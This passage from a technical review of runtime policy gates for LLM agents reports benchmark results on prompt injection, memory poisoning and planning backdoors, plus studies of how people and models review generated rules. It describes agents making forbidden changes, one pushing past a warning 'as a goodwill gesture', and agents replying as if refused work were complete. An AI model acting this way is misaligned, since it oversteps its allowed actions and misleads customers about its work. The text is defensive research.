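If one "yes" may cover a whole batch of changes, the rates without the gate drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The gate still lowers them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

In the airline setting, the agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. Even so, the share of tasks it completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that increase could be chance. The share it completed in all four attempts rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which is probably not chance. In retail, success barely changed. The same ten airline rules also reduced the violation rate of another agent, Llama 3.3 70B, from 86.9% to 7.1%, although it made only 28 changes in 250 conversations.

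The compiled airline rules did at least as well as handwritten ones. An agent completed 47.6% of tasks behind the compiled gate, compared with 42.8% behind the handwritten rules and 46.4% behind the frontier model's rules, which cost $1.02 to compile. Only the difference between the compiled and handwritten rules was statistically significant, and only for single attempts.

Most of the remaining retail violations come from gaps in the rules. Two clauses never became rules, and the confirmation rule didn't cover the tool for changing a customer's address. The gap in the confirmation rule accounts for most of another 14 violations. The compiler proposed rules for only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. It checks only the rules it has, so it can't detect a missing one.

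On AgentDojo, the cost of the gate depends heavily on the job:

| Environment | Attacks succeeded, no gate | Attacks succeeded, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend a hotel in its text, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. In the fifth, the agent added an attacker's event to the calendar. The policy allows an event only if the user asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule used a predicate that checks only whether the user has asked for some change, and this user had asked for an email. The rule had passed every structural check because the predicate exists and suits the tool, even though it requires less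 than the policy clause.

Yu and colleagues tested their own company's product and haven't released the compiler or the gate. They wrote the predicates, the AgentDojo policies, and the handwritten rules used to count violations, though the τ²-bench policies come from the benchmark. They published the rules they enforced, the handwritten rules, and the compilation reports, and describe several failures in detail.

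Even the separate count is unreliable on cabin changes, because the handwritten airline rules contain the same mistake about them as the compiled rules. When both sets ran over the conversations recorded without a gate, the handwritten rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals, including the wrong ones. The effect on the totals is small, since only 10 of the 234 airline violations are cabin changes that broke no other rule. Still, two sets of rules can match and both be wrong, even when people wrote one of them.

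### Proving that the code meets a condition

Tests cover the cases that someone has chosen, while a proof covers every possible input. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, a Google system, have a model write both a guard and the conditions it must meet. Nagini, a program that checks proofs about Python code, then compares the two:

1. From a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses," the model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. From the same request, it also writes a list of logical conditions.
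2. A model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading.
3. A model writes tests, and the software runs them and returns any failures for correction.
4. A model turns the conditions into Nagini's notation, and Nagini tries to prove that the function meets them. If it can't, its error message goes back to the model.

In the usual notation, the goal is to prove {P} code {Q}, which means that if P holds before the code runs, Q holds afterwards. For the shop's first rule, the model might produce:

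```python
def allow_refund(days_since_order: int) -> bool:
    Ensures(Implies(days_since_order > 30, not Result()))
    if days_since_order > 30:
        return False
    return True
```

`Ensures` introduces the condition, which here requires the result to be `False` whenever the order is more than 30 days old. If the model had written `300` in the code, the proof would fail, because an order from 31 days ago would get a refund. This version meets the condition, so the proof succeeds.

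The rule is still wrong because the shop's 30 days start at delivery. A customer who ordered 35 days ago and received the parcel yesterday should get a refund, but this function refuses it. The model mistranslated "delivered" as "ordered" in both the code and the condition, and the proof shows only that the two agree.

The condition is also too weak. A function containing only `return False` would meet it, because the condition doesn't require the function to allow anything. Miculicich and colleagues ask the model to cover both allowed and denied cases, which should help, but weak conditions are a common problem. *Re:Form* (2025), which trains models to write programs with proofs, analysed 115 failures and found that the specification was too weak in 60 of them. In many of those 60, the program was proved to meet its specification, but the specification guaranteed less than the reference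 version.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) states the goal as Beh(S) = Beh(R), meaning that the specification S should allow exactly the behaviour that the requirement R allows. When the code is wrong, a faithful specification should make the proof fail. If the proof succeeds anyway, the specification may be too weak, or the model may have copied the code's mistake into it. This copying can happen in VeriGuard because the model that revises the conditions also receives the previous version of the code.

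The value of the proof therefore depends on whether the two misreadings are independent. Suppose the code and the condition each have a 2% chance of misreading the rule. If the misreadings are independent, both are wrong for 0.04% of rules, and the chance that this happens at least once in a set of 45 rules is less than 2%. If the model always makes the same mistake in both, the proof detects none of the mistakes, and the chance of at least one wrong rule in the set remains 60%.

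Using one model for the code and another for the conditions may help less than it seems. *FCP* (2026), which proposes a way to verify what models produce, reports that different models make correlated errors, whether they write code, formal conditions or labels. Earlier research found the same for programs that people wrote independently.

### What the proof adds in VeriGuard

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which includes direct and indirect prompt injection, false entries in an agent's memory, and hidden triggers in its planning instructions. They compared it with a model-based guard that received the same information and judged each action directly, without writing any code. The figures are averages over the four kinds of attack:

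| Agent | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, model-based guard | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

No attacks succeeded against either defence, so a guard didn't need code or proofs to stop the attacks in this benchmark. VeriGuard's advantage is that the agent completed more tasks with it than with the other defence.

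Part of that advantage may come from asking the agent for a new plan after blocking a suspicious tool call. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 63.3% of tasks when VeriGuard did both. When VeriGuard only blocked the call, the agent completed 38.1%, slightly less than with the model-based guard. Asking for a new plan without blocking anything let 11.9% of attacks succeed.

When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the generated code alone cut attack success from 53.5% to 9.97%. They report that attack success had already reached zero before they added formal verification, so the experiment doesn't show that verification helped. Verification could still rule out errors that the benchmark never triggers.

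VeriGuard also did well on two tests of access control. It made no mistakes on questions about hospital databases. On web tasks with rules about which users may do what, it caught 99% to 100% of violations, but 5% to 9% of its refusals were wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether those errors came from the conditions or from the arguments the guard received.

Each time the guard runs, a model reads the agent's recent text and fills in those arguments, such as the recipients of an email. If a shop's guard had an argument `manager_approved`, a customer could write "my manager has already approved this," and the model might fill in `True`. The proof would still hold, because it covers what the function does with its arguments, not whether they are true. NOMOS uses no model at this step and ignores the agent's claims, but it accepts the user's messages as a source of facts, so it too would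 need to take a manager's approval from the shop's records.

### Can a generated guard guarantee anything?

Hong and colleagues argue that guards written by a model, like guards run by a model, "remain probabilistic and cannot provide guarantees." In their experiments, a researcher wrote every check by hand.

The objection is valid for a system that writes new guard code for each request, as GuardAgent does, because nobody can examine the code before it runs. It is also valid for VeriGuard as the researchers tested it, because a model interprets the agent's data before every decision.

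It is too broad for a rule that a model wrote last month and nobody has changed since. Chance affected how the model wrote the rule, but the rule is now a fixed program that the shop can test, replay and prove things about, just as if an employee had written it. Handwritten rules need the same checks. Besides the error about cabin changes, the handwritten retail rules at first allowed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for itself.

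Someone still has to check the program, and check it again whenever a model regenerates the rules. Miculicich and colleagues accept that their proofs are only as sound as the conditions, and that a user has to confirm by hand that the conditions match what was meant. VeriGuard can also run without a user, with a model answering its own questions about the request, but then no one has confirmed the conditions.

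Some systems combine an exact rule with a model's judgment of the facts. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) check rules about the order of events, such as shipping a product only after payment. A model labels each event, and a formal procedure then checks whether the sequence breaks a rule. They prove the procedure sound under certain conditions, and the combined system detects violations better than models that judge the whole record. But if the model labels "I'll pay tomorrow" as a payment, the procedure will reach the wrong conclusion.

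Before an agent runs, *FCP* aims to prove which rules will hold whatever the model outputs and which still depend on the model. This distinction is more useful than whether a person or a model wrote the guard. A guard that reads approvals from a list only managers can edit will hold whatever the model outputs, even if a model wrote the guard. But if a handwritten guard asks a model whether the manager sounded happy with the refund, the rule still depends on the model.

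## Whether people can review the generated code

People often call code transparent because a manager who reads `amount > 50` in a gate can object to it before it blocks any refunds. This helps only if she notices when a line departs from her instruction. She would probably catch `amount > 500`, but people have done poorly enough in studies of less obvious errors that a shop shouldn't treat a manager's reading of the code as proof that it matches the policy.

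### Judging generated assertions

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to review assertions that a language model had written. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. Those in the experiment check a function's result after it runs, much as a scoring program checks an agent's work.

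Two-thirds of the participants were professional developers. Each participant judged ten items. An item contained a short function, an English description of what the function should do, and an assertion. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly. The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion.

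Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they weren't simply guessing, but they missed about half of the errors. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when they were right.

For the policy of 45 rules, each 98% likely to be right, a reviewer who did equally well would raise the chance that every rule is right from 40% to 63%. On average, she would also question 11 or 12 correct rules.

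One function in the experiment takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and returns `True` if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and colleagues give an example of a faulty assertion for it. Rewritten with an `if`, and with `answer` for what the function returned, it works like this:

```python
if answer:
    assert any(a != b and abs(a - b) < threshold
               for a in numbers for b in numbers)
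```

When the answer is `True`, the assertion looks for a pair that is close enough. The condition `a != b` is meant to stop the assertion from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values instead of positions. For the list `[2.0, 2.0]` and a threshold of 0.5, `True` is the right answer because the two numbers are zero apart, but the assertion skips this pair, finds no other, and raises an error. It also checks nothing when the answer is `False`, so a function that always returned `False` would pass.

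In the experiment, 77% of participants recognized the correct assertion for this function, and 18% recognized the incorrect one.

A refund gate could contain the same mistake. Suppose the shop decides that the $50 limit applies to the whole order, so that an agent can't split $90 into two refunds of $45. A model might write:

```python
others = sum(r.amount for r in order.refunds if r.amount != amount)
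if amount + others > 50 and not manager_approved(order):
    return "block: needs a manager's approval"
```

The condition `r.amount != amount` is meant to keep the current refund from counting twice, but it excludes every refund of the same amount. The gate would therefore block a split into $50 and $40 but allow two refunds of $45.

### Explanations beside the code

An obvious remedy is to have the model explain its code in English. Kaufman and colleagues tested this by adding comments to most of the assertions and leaving the rest uncommented. Some comments matched the assertion exactly. Others described a condition that was stricter than the assertion, looser, or stricter in some ways and looser in others.

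Comments didn't make participants more accurate overall, and even exact comments gave no significant benefit over no comment. Participants did worse with looser comments, which leave out something the assertion requires, than with exact ones. They judged 54% of assertions correctly with a looser comment, compared with 63% with no comment, although that difference could be due to chance. They were also more confident with looser comments, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99.

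A looser comment in a refund gate might be "No refunds after 30 days" when the code below it also refuses refunds on sale items. A manager who reads the comment first has no reason to look for a rule about sale items.

Several of the systems that translate policies store the original policy sentence beside each rule, which lets reviewers compare the two, but reviewers may miss errors even so. Participants in this experiment also had an English description of what the function should do, and they still accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

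Participants judged type checks and simple arithmetic equalities more accurately than other assertions, and if-then conditions somewhat less accurately. The if-then result is only borderline significant, but many policy rules are if-then conditions. The researchers found no evidence that more experienced programmers were more accurate.

The experiment is weak evidence of how well a trained policy reviewer would do with a short rule file, because participants spent about two minutes on each item and the functions were new to them. A manager checking rules for her own refund policy already knows the policy and can spend an afternoon on the review. People corrected the rules for LEANGUARD by hand, so careful readers do find some errors. On the other hand, half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong. In a policy where 98% of the rules are right, a reviewer might read dozens of correct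 ones before reaching an error, and may well have stopped looking closely by then.

### How people miss the error

Kaufman and colleagues also had ten people think aloud while judging five assertions each. Most began with the English description and then looked for the same requirements in the code. This works well when the code omits a requirement, as when one participant quickly saw that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion."

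Checking off requirements against the code probably works less well when every requirement has a counterpart but one counterpart is slightly wrong. For example, `a != b` looks like a reasonable translation of "two numbers", so a reader may move on.

Trying the list `[2.0, 2.0]` would expose the error. But when participants used a counterexample to reject an assertion, they usually already suspected that it was wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 of the 50 answers, and those 12 included seven of the 11 wrong answers. Ten people are too few to give reliable rates, but these sessions suggest that reviewers should try awkward cases even when the code looks right.

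### Students and scientists

The manager at the shop may never have learned to program, and the closest evidence comes from beginners. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, Zi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave five tasks each to 32 students who had finished one introductory course. In each task, a student read a function's description and predicted its results for three inputs, then read model-written code for the same problem and predicted what that code would return.

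The students got all three predictions right for the description in 95 of the 160 tasks, but for the code in only 52. Many didn't know the Python features the model used.

Half of the programs were faulty. One was supposed to reverse the letters of each word in a list and then sort the words, but it reversed the letters again after sorting. Given "bad" and "cat", it returns "bad" and "cat" instead of "dab" and "tac".

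The researchers had reminded the students that the code might contain bugs. Even so, 29 of the 32 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something different. Only three said they had assumed the code would work. A manager who knows exactly what her policy should do could likewise misread the code as doing it. The test was harder than an ordinary review in one respect, because students had to work out what the faulty code would return, and some who noticed a bug couldn't do this.

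Experienced users miss errors too. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, interviewed 14 researchers and examined chat logs that some of them shared. She found three cases in which a researcher had missed a problem:

- One researcher asked ChatGPT to write a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program smoothed the data over twice the specified window. It also contained a block labelled "merge close bursts" that merged nothing. The researcher noticed nothing unusual until the interview.
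- Another asked which of two attention checks to use in an online experiment. ChatGPT chose one for its style and error handling, although the two checks gave participants different instructions and different numbers of attempts.
- A third asked for a new feature in a program that controlled cameras. ChatGPT also removed the code that turned the cameras on, and the researcher discovered the next day that they had recorded nothing overnight.

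O'Brien's interviews show why researchers' checks can miss errors, though she can't estimate from these cases how often this happens. Most researchers ran the code and looked at the output, which reveals a crash but may not reveal a smoothing window of the wrong size. Some relied on the model's own explanation, including one who accepted an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it."

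The same habit would be risky with a gate. If a manager tries a few ordinary refunds and they all go through, she can't tell a correct gate from one that never blocks anything.

### A model as the reviewer

A shop could ask a second model to do the reading. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models programming tasks with correct solutions and asked whether the code met the requirement. The table shows how often each model correctly answered "yes" on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks:

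| Model | Yes or no only | With an explanation | With an explanation and a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1% | 56.7% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0% | 69.5% | 67.0% |

Asking for more reasoning made the models reject more correct code. Jin and Chen suggest that asking a model for a fix makes it look for something to fix. However, Claude did better on another set of tasks when asked for an explanation.

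GPT-4o's score on HumanEval rose to 85.4% when the prompt asked it to describe the requirement, describe what the code did, and then compare the two. However, every program in this test was correct, so a model that always said the code met the requirement would have scored 100%. The prompt may have made GPT-4o more accurate, or it may only have made it more lenient.

The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), adds a faulty version of each program and tests a newer Claude model. Jin and Chen again found that models often reject correct code, especially when they also have to explain and fix it. They propose checking a model's objection by running tests on both the original program and the model's fix.

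Models have changed since then, and newer results show a different problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports how often ten models accepted correct and wrong code. Four of them show the range:

| Reviewer | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.2% | 77.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 58.5% | 54.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.6% | 40.4% |

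GPT-6 Astra accepted correct and wrong code at almost the same rate, so its approval was almost no evidence that the code was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished the two best of the ten models, but it still approved more than three-quarters of the wrong code. These rates show that a recent model isn't automatically a reliable reviewer, though they come from one set of tasks, and a model may do much better with a two-line refund rule.

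At these rates, Opus 5.5 reviewing the 45-rule policy would, on average, find less than a quarter of the wrong rules and flag three or four correct ones. Astra would find about 60% of the wrong rules but also flag about 26 correct ones. A shop that wants to use a model this way should first test it on some rules with known errors.

### More code than people can read

Even a good reviewer has limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit each change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the product.

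By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, and still approved around 50% without comment. An approval in the company's records therefore became weaker evidence that anyone had examined the code closely.

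The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. It merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is reassuring, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss some defects. They would be particularly weak for a refund gate, because customers would complain about refunds it wrongly blocked but not ones it wrongly allowed.

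Developers at another large software company describe similar pressure in a survey by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who answered a question about how often they review less thoroughly than they would like, 47% said this now happens more often and 19% said less often. Developers also reported larger code changes and more authors who couldn't explain their own code. Most thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but those who used it for reviews didn't find it any easier to keep up.

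A shop with 45 rules has much less to review, as long as it translates the policy once and keeps the result. If a model rewrites the whole file whenever someone edits a sentence of the policy, the manager has to review all 45 rules again. It is better to regenerate only the rules that depend on the edited sentence and show her what changed.

### What to show the reviewer

Using a restricted language such as Cedar is one way to make review easier. But the mistake with two refunds of $45 could then occur in the software that calculates the total for Cedar, so the manager's rule would look correct but use a wrong number. The experiments with programmers and students used Python, so they don't show whether people judge Cedar rules more accurately.

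Some indirect evidence supports keeping one rule for each requirement in the policy. The people who thought aloud did well when they could compare requirements one by one, and a manager can do that more easily if the rules follow the order of her policy. This helps more with spotting missing requirements than with spotting a condition that is present but wrong.

For those errors, the shop can show the manager what the program does in particular cases. Here are three results from the faulty refund gate, with no manager's approval on record:

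| Request | Earlier refund on the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $45 | None | Allowed |
| Refund $40 | $50 | Blocked |
| Refund $45 | $45 | Allowed |

The manager can object to the last row without knowing Python or already suspecting an error. People in the think-aloud sessions usually turned to counterexamples when they already suspected one.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. All 32 students in the study by Zi and colleagues found the input and output examples useful, and 26 found the written descriptions clear. These opinions don't show that the examples help people catch errors. Kaufman and colleagues also point to TiCoder, a 2024 system that generates tests and uses them to work out with a developer what the code should do.

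The method depends on choosing the right cases. Without the last row, the faulty gate would look correct in the table. Good cases come from tests at the limits of each rule and from requests on which several translations of the policy disagree. With cases chosen this way, the manager doesn't have to read hundreds of routine refunds.

When the policy is unclear, as with the $50 limit, a reviewer could approve either version of the code. The developer should ask the manager, ideally about a specific case: "A customer has already received $45 for this order and wants another $45. Do you need to approve it?" None of these studies measures how many errors such questions prevent, but asking one takes less time than a code review. The manager should then add her answer to the written policy so that the next translation doesn't rely on another guess.

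## Running the checks and keeping an audit record

A customer tells the refund assistant that order W2890 arrived broken, and the assistant emits `issue_refund(order_id="W2890", amount=64)`. The shop's gate then handles the call in five steps:

1. It intercepts the call before the payment system receives it.
2. It collects the facts from the shop's own records. The order arrived 12 days ago, nobody has refunded any of it, and the list of approvals that only managers can edit has no entry for it.
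3. It applies the rules. The order is recent enough, but $64 is above the $50 limit and no manager has approved it.
4. It blocks the call and returns the rule that failed. The agent asks a manager, who approves the $64, and then repeats the call. This time the gate passes it to the payment system.
5. It writes both decisions to a record that the agent can't edit.

Every call that can move money has to take this route. If the shop adds a `send_store_credit` tool and connects it directly to the payment system, the agent can pay out $64 without approval, because the gate never receives the call. Lookups can matter too, since an agent could reveal one customer's details to another. In customer-service tests of LEANGUARD by Sankar and colleagues, 268 of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped were for a record that didn't belong to the customer.

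The agent's statements don't count as facts, even when it sincerely claims that a manager has approved a refund. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, apply the same principle to completed steps. Their agents carry out simulated projects in which each step should normally happen only once. The gate counts a step as done when it receives a valid receipt, not when the agent writes that it has finished.

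Correct rules are of little use when they are applied to wrong facts. Zhang and colleagues deliberately added errors to the gate's record of each project. Agents completed 98% of projects without a mistake when the record was accurate, 72% when it averaged about 0.8 errors per project, and 6% when it averaged 6.5.

### Approvals that work only once

If the manager's approval stayed valid after the refund, the agent could pay the customer $64 repeatedly. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to one action, its arguments, the record it affects, the state of the database and the details shown to the user. A confirmation for a $64 refund on order W2890 can't authorize a $70 refund or a refund on another order.

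LEANGUARD also marks the confirmation as used before it runs the tool. Suppose the payment system stops responding halfway through. The gate can't determine whether the customer received the money, and if the approval were still valid, a retry could bring the total to $128. LEANGUARD keeps the approval reserved until someone finds out what happened. The disadvantage is that a customer whose payment did fail has to wait for a person to check.

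*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how an agent that retries, or resumes after a crash, can carry out one approval several times. This can happen even with single-use codes if the software issues a new code for every attempt. The shop should count the uses of the approval itself and keep that count outside anything that a rollback restores. Otherwise, restoring yesterday's data would make a used approval look unused.

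### What failing closed costs

A gate that fails closed has to treat "unknown" differently from "no". For example, a rule might allow a refund if the order is `not already_refunded`. If the database is down and the software treats the missing answer as "no", the condition becomes true and the gate allows the refund. LEANGUARD keeps errors separate from false values and blocks the call if any relevant part of the check produces an error.

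The drawback is that ordinary faults stop legitimate work. Of the 1,702 calls stopped in the customer-service tests, 72 ran into a software fault in handling the precision of prices. In a shop, a database outage would stop every refund until someone fixed it.

Failing closed explains little of LEANGUARD's large loss on DTap, where completion of ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents in that test could read public data and the customer's own records but not change anything. For the 1,918 cases that agents solved only without the gate, Sankar and colleagues identified its first intervention:

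| First intervention | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refused to register a patient in a medical task | 992 |
| Refused a change that nobody had authorized | 810 |
| Failed closed because of missing data, a format error or an unclear effect | 103 |
| None | 13 |

Failing closed was the first intervention in only about 5% of the cases. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need a change, task completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. In travel, both rates fell to zero. The travel agent couldn't book anything for customers or attackers, so this result is little evidence of how well a gate would work if it allowed bookings.

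The gate also can't block harmful text. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

### After a refusal

The gate needs to report a refusal to the agent immediately. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' gate, which reported refusals only on the next turn, 70 of 86 replies to refused attempts read as if the work were complete. A customer who got such a reply would wait for money that nobody had sent. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, none of 89 replies read that way.

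Naming the failed rule in a refusal also helps. When LEANGUARD refused actions without explanation, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases. When the refusal included the rule and a hint, they did so in 48 of 526. Agents finished 72.7% of tasks without a gate, 70.9% with explained refusals, and 68.9% with unexplained ones. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant.

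Sankar and colleagues also tested whether Lean could correct a refused call without the model. The search tries small edits, such as a different payment method, and returns one only with a proof that the rules allow it. It found corrections for 88 of 252 old refusals caused by a wrong argument, usually in a few milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so their effect on live conversations is unknown. Someone also has to specify which edits are acceptable, because reducing the $64 refund to $50 would satisfy the approval rule but leave the customer $14 short.

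### Rules about earlier events

Some rules depend on what has already happened. The shop may want the agent to verify a customer's identity before a refund, or to keep the customer list out of emails to suppliers. The gate needs its own history to check these rules, because the software around an agent often summarizes older messages to save space. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints.

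*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which first appeared in February 2026 as PCAS. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as events, and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Developers write the rules in Datalog, a language originally made for querying databases, or have FORGE translate them from ordinary language.

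Suppose the shop's assistant reads supplier.txt, which an attacker has edited, then reads the customer list, and then tries to email the supplier. These rules, adapted from the paper, block the email:

```text
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Secret(e)  :- SensitiveInput(e).
Secret(e)  :- DependsOn(e, d), Secret(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), Secret(a).
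```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line labels the supplier's file as tainted. The second passes the label to anything that depends on the file, however many steps later. Lines three and four do the same for the customer list, and the last line denies an outside email that carries both labels. If one rule denies an action and another allows it, the action is denied. If no rule applies, the system uses the developer's default.

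FORGE treats the model as a black box, so it must treat everything the agent has read as a possible influence on the email. After reading both files, the agent couldn't even send the supplier a message that said only "thank you". CaMeL can be more precise because it tracks individual values through a fixed program, but FORGE lets the agent choose each step as it works. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as information-flow control while letting the agent complete substantially more tasks.

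Datalog treats a missing fact as false, which can make a rule either too strict or too loose. In a rule that denies large refunds with `not HasApproval(a)`, a missing approval blocks the refund, as it should. In the email rules, a missing `UntrustedInput` label lets the email through, so the shop has to label every outside source correctly.

LEANGUARD handles history with three operators:

- `PREVIOUS` checks the last relevant event, such as whether the agent's last action on this order was to read it.
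- `ONCE` checks whether something happened at any earlier point, such as an identity check.
- `SINCE` checks whether a condition has held continuously from an earlier event until now. The shop could require that the customer's payment account hasn't changed since the identity check.

A rule can limit each operator to a time period, such as the last ten minutes, or to events about one customer or order. Without such limits, an identity check for one customer could count for the next customer.

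### What LEANGUARD's theorem covers

LEANGUARD allows a call only if a permission covers it, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies and the check produces no error. The theorem guarantees that, for every policy written in LEANGUARD's rule language and every possible history, any call the program allows satisfies the mathematical definition of these conditions, including the operators that refer to the past. Lean checks the proof when developers build the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation.

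The theorem does not cover the translation from English, the accuracy of the records, or the step that turns a conversation into a recorded confirmation. In the customer-service tests, a model performed that last step by reading the proposed action and the conversation, then simulating the customer's response on a confirmation screen.

The hand-corrected policies for those tests contain 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the gate, the 33 forbidden calls that changed something occurred in 28 of 1,390 conversations, and 17 of those calls lacked a required earlier step, such as identifying the customer. The true number may be higher because the researchers couldn't check confirmations when they replayed the conversations. The count of zero with the gate is expected because the gate and the count used the same rules.

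There are two readings of why the model judge's flags fell only from 9.7% to 5.6% of conversations. The first is that the gate covers less than half of the problem, and the second is that the judge is often wrong. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 85 flagged calls that the gate had allowed:

| Reason for the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| The judge found no valid consent, but the gate had a confirmation on record | 33 |
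| The judge lacked a fact that the gate had, such as that the customer was abroad | 15 |
| The Lean rules don't cover the matter | 35 |
| The call only read data | 2 |

Most of the 35 calls in the third row support the first reading. They include premature transfers to a human agent, which the English policy restricts but the Lean rules don't. Nine of the 35 concern the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, which neither the English policy nor the Lean rules regulate. The 15 calls in the second row are more likely to be the judge's errors.

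The 33 disputes about consent could be read either way, because a model created the confirmations and another model call judged them. In a separate run that gave the agent explanations, some confirmations were clearly wrong, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. A real confirmation button would settle most of these disputes.

### Sixteen rules from one model call

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a model could write a gate's rules in a single call. Given τ²-bench's airline policy, Qwen3-235B wrote 16 rules that block forbidden changes. The rules were correct in 32 of 33 handwritten test cases. In the other case, they wrongly let a customer pay for a flight change with a travel certificate.

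The researchers also compared the rules with the benchmark's reference solutions and revised two rules as a result. One revision lets passengers switch between airports in the same city, such as LaGuardia and JFK. The finished rules blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used those solutions to correct the rules.

They then compared different ways of using the rules:

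| Agent and method | Tasks completed | Conversations with a wrong change | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no gate | 39.0% | 54.0% | 26 |
| Qwen3-235B, relevant facts shown | 52.0% | 38.0% | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B, warning before a forbidden call | 49.0% | 44.0% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, gate | 54.0% | 35.0% | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, no gate | 73.0% | 28.5% | 7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, gate | 75.5% | 26.0% | 0 |

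In the second row, the tools returned their usual results with a note showing what the rules allowed. In the third, the software blocked a forbidden call the first time but let it through if the agent repeated it. One agent, under pressure from a simulated customer, replied, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

Task completion rates were similar with notes, warnings and the gate, so the gate's main advantage is that it prevented every change the rules forbid. However, the gate's count of zero violations is based on the same 16 rules it enforces, whereas NOMOS's reduction in violations was measured against a separately written set.

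The gate clearly helped the larger model, which had often attempted forbidden changes. It made no significant difference to the smaller one, whose mistakes were mostly wrong flights, payments or passenger details in changes that the policy allowed. A refund gate has the same limit. If a customer asks for a refund on a broken lamp but the agent refunds the chair from the same order, the refund's amount and date may still satisfy every rule.

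### Conditions that only a model can evaluate

A model has to interpret a complaint's text to decide whether it describes damage, because no database field records this. Exact rules can still determine what the system does with the model's answer.

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, divide the work this way to check a chatbot's replies. A model answers true-or-false questions, such as whether the user's request is harmful. The software reads the probabilities the model gives to the next words "True" and "False" and rescales them:

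```text
p = P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))
```

If "True" has a probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.15, p is 0.8. ProbLog, a logic language that works with probabilities, then applies the rules. Suppose a shop's rule requires both that a complaint describes damage (0.8) and that the photo shows the same item (0.7). If the two are independent, the rule holds with a probability of 0.56, just above PL-Guard's threshold of 0.5. If the first probability were 0.6, the result would be 0.42, and the shop would refuse.

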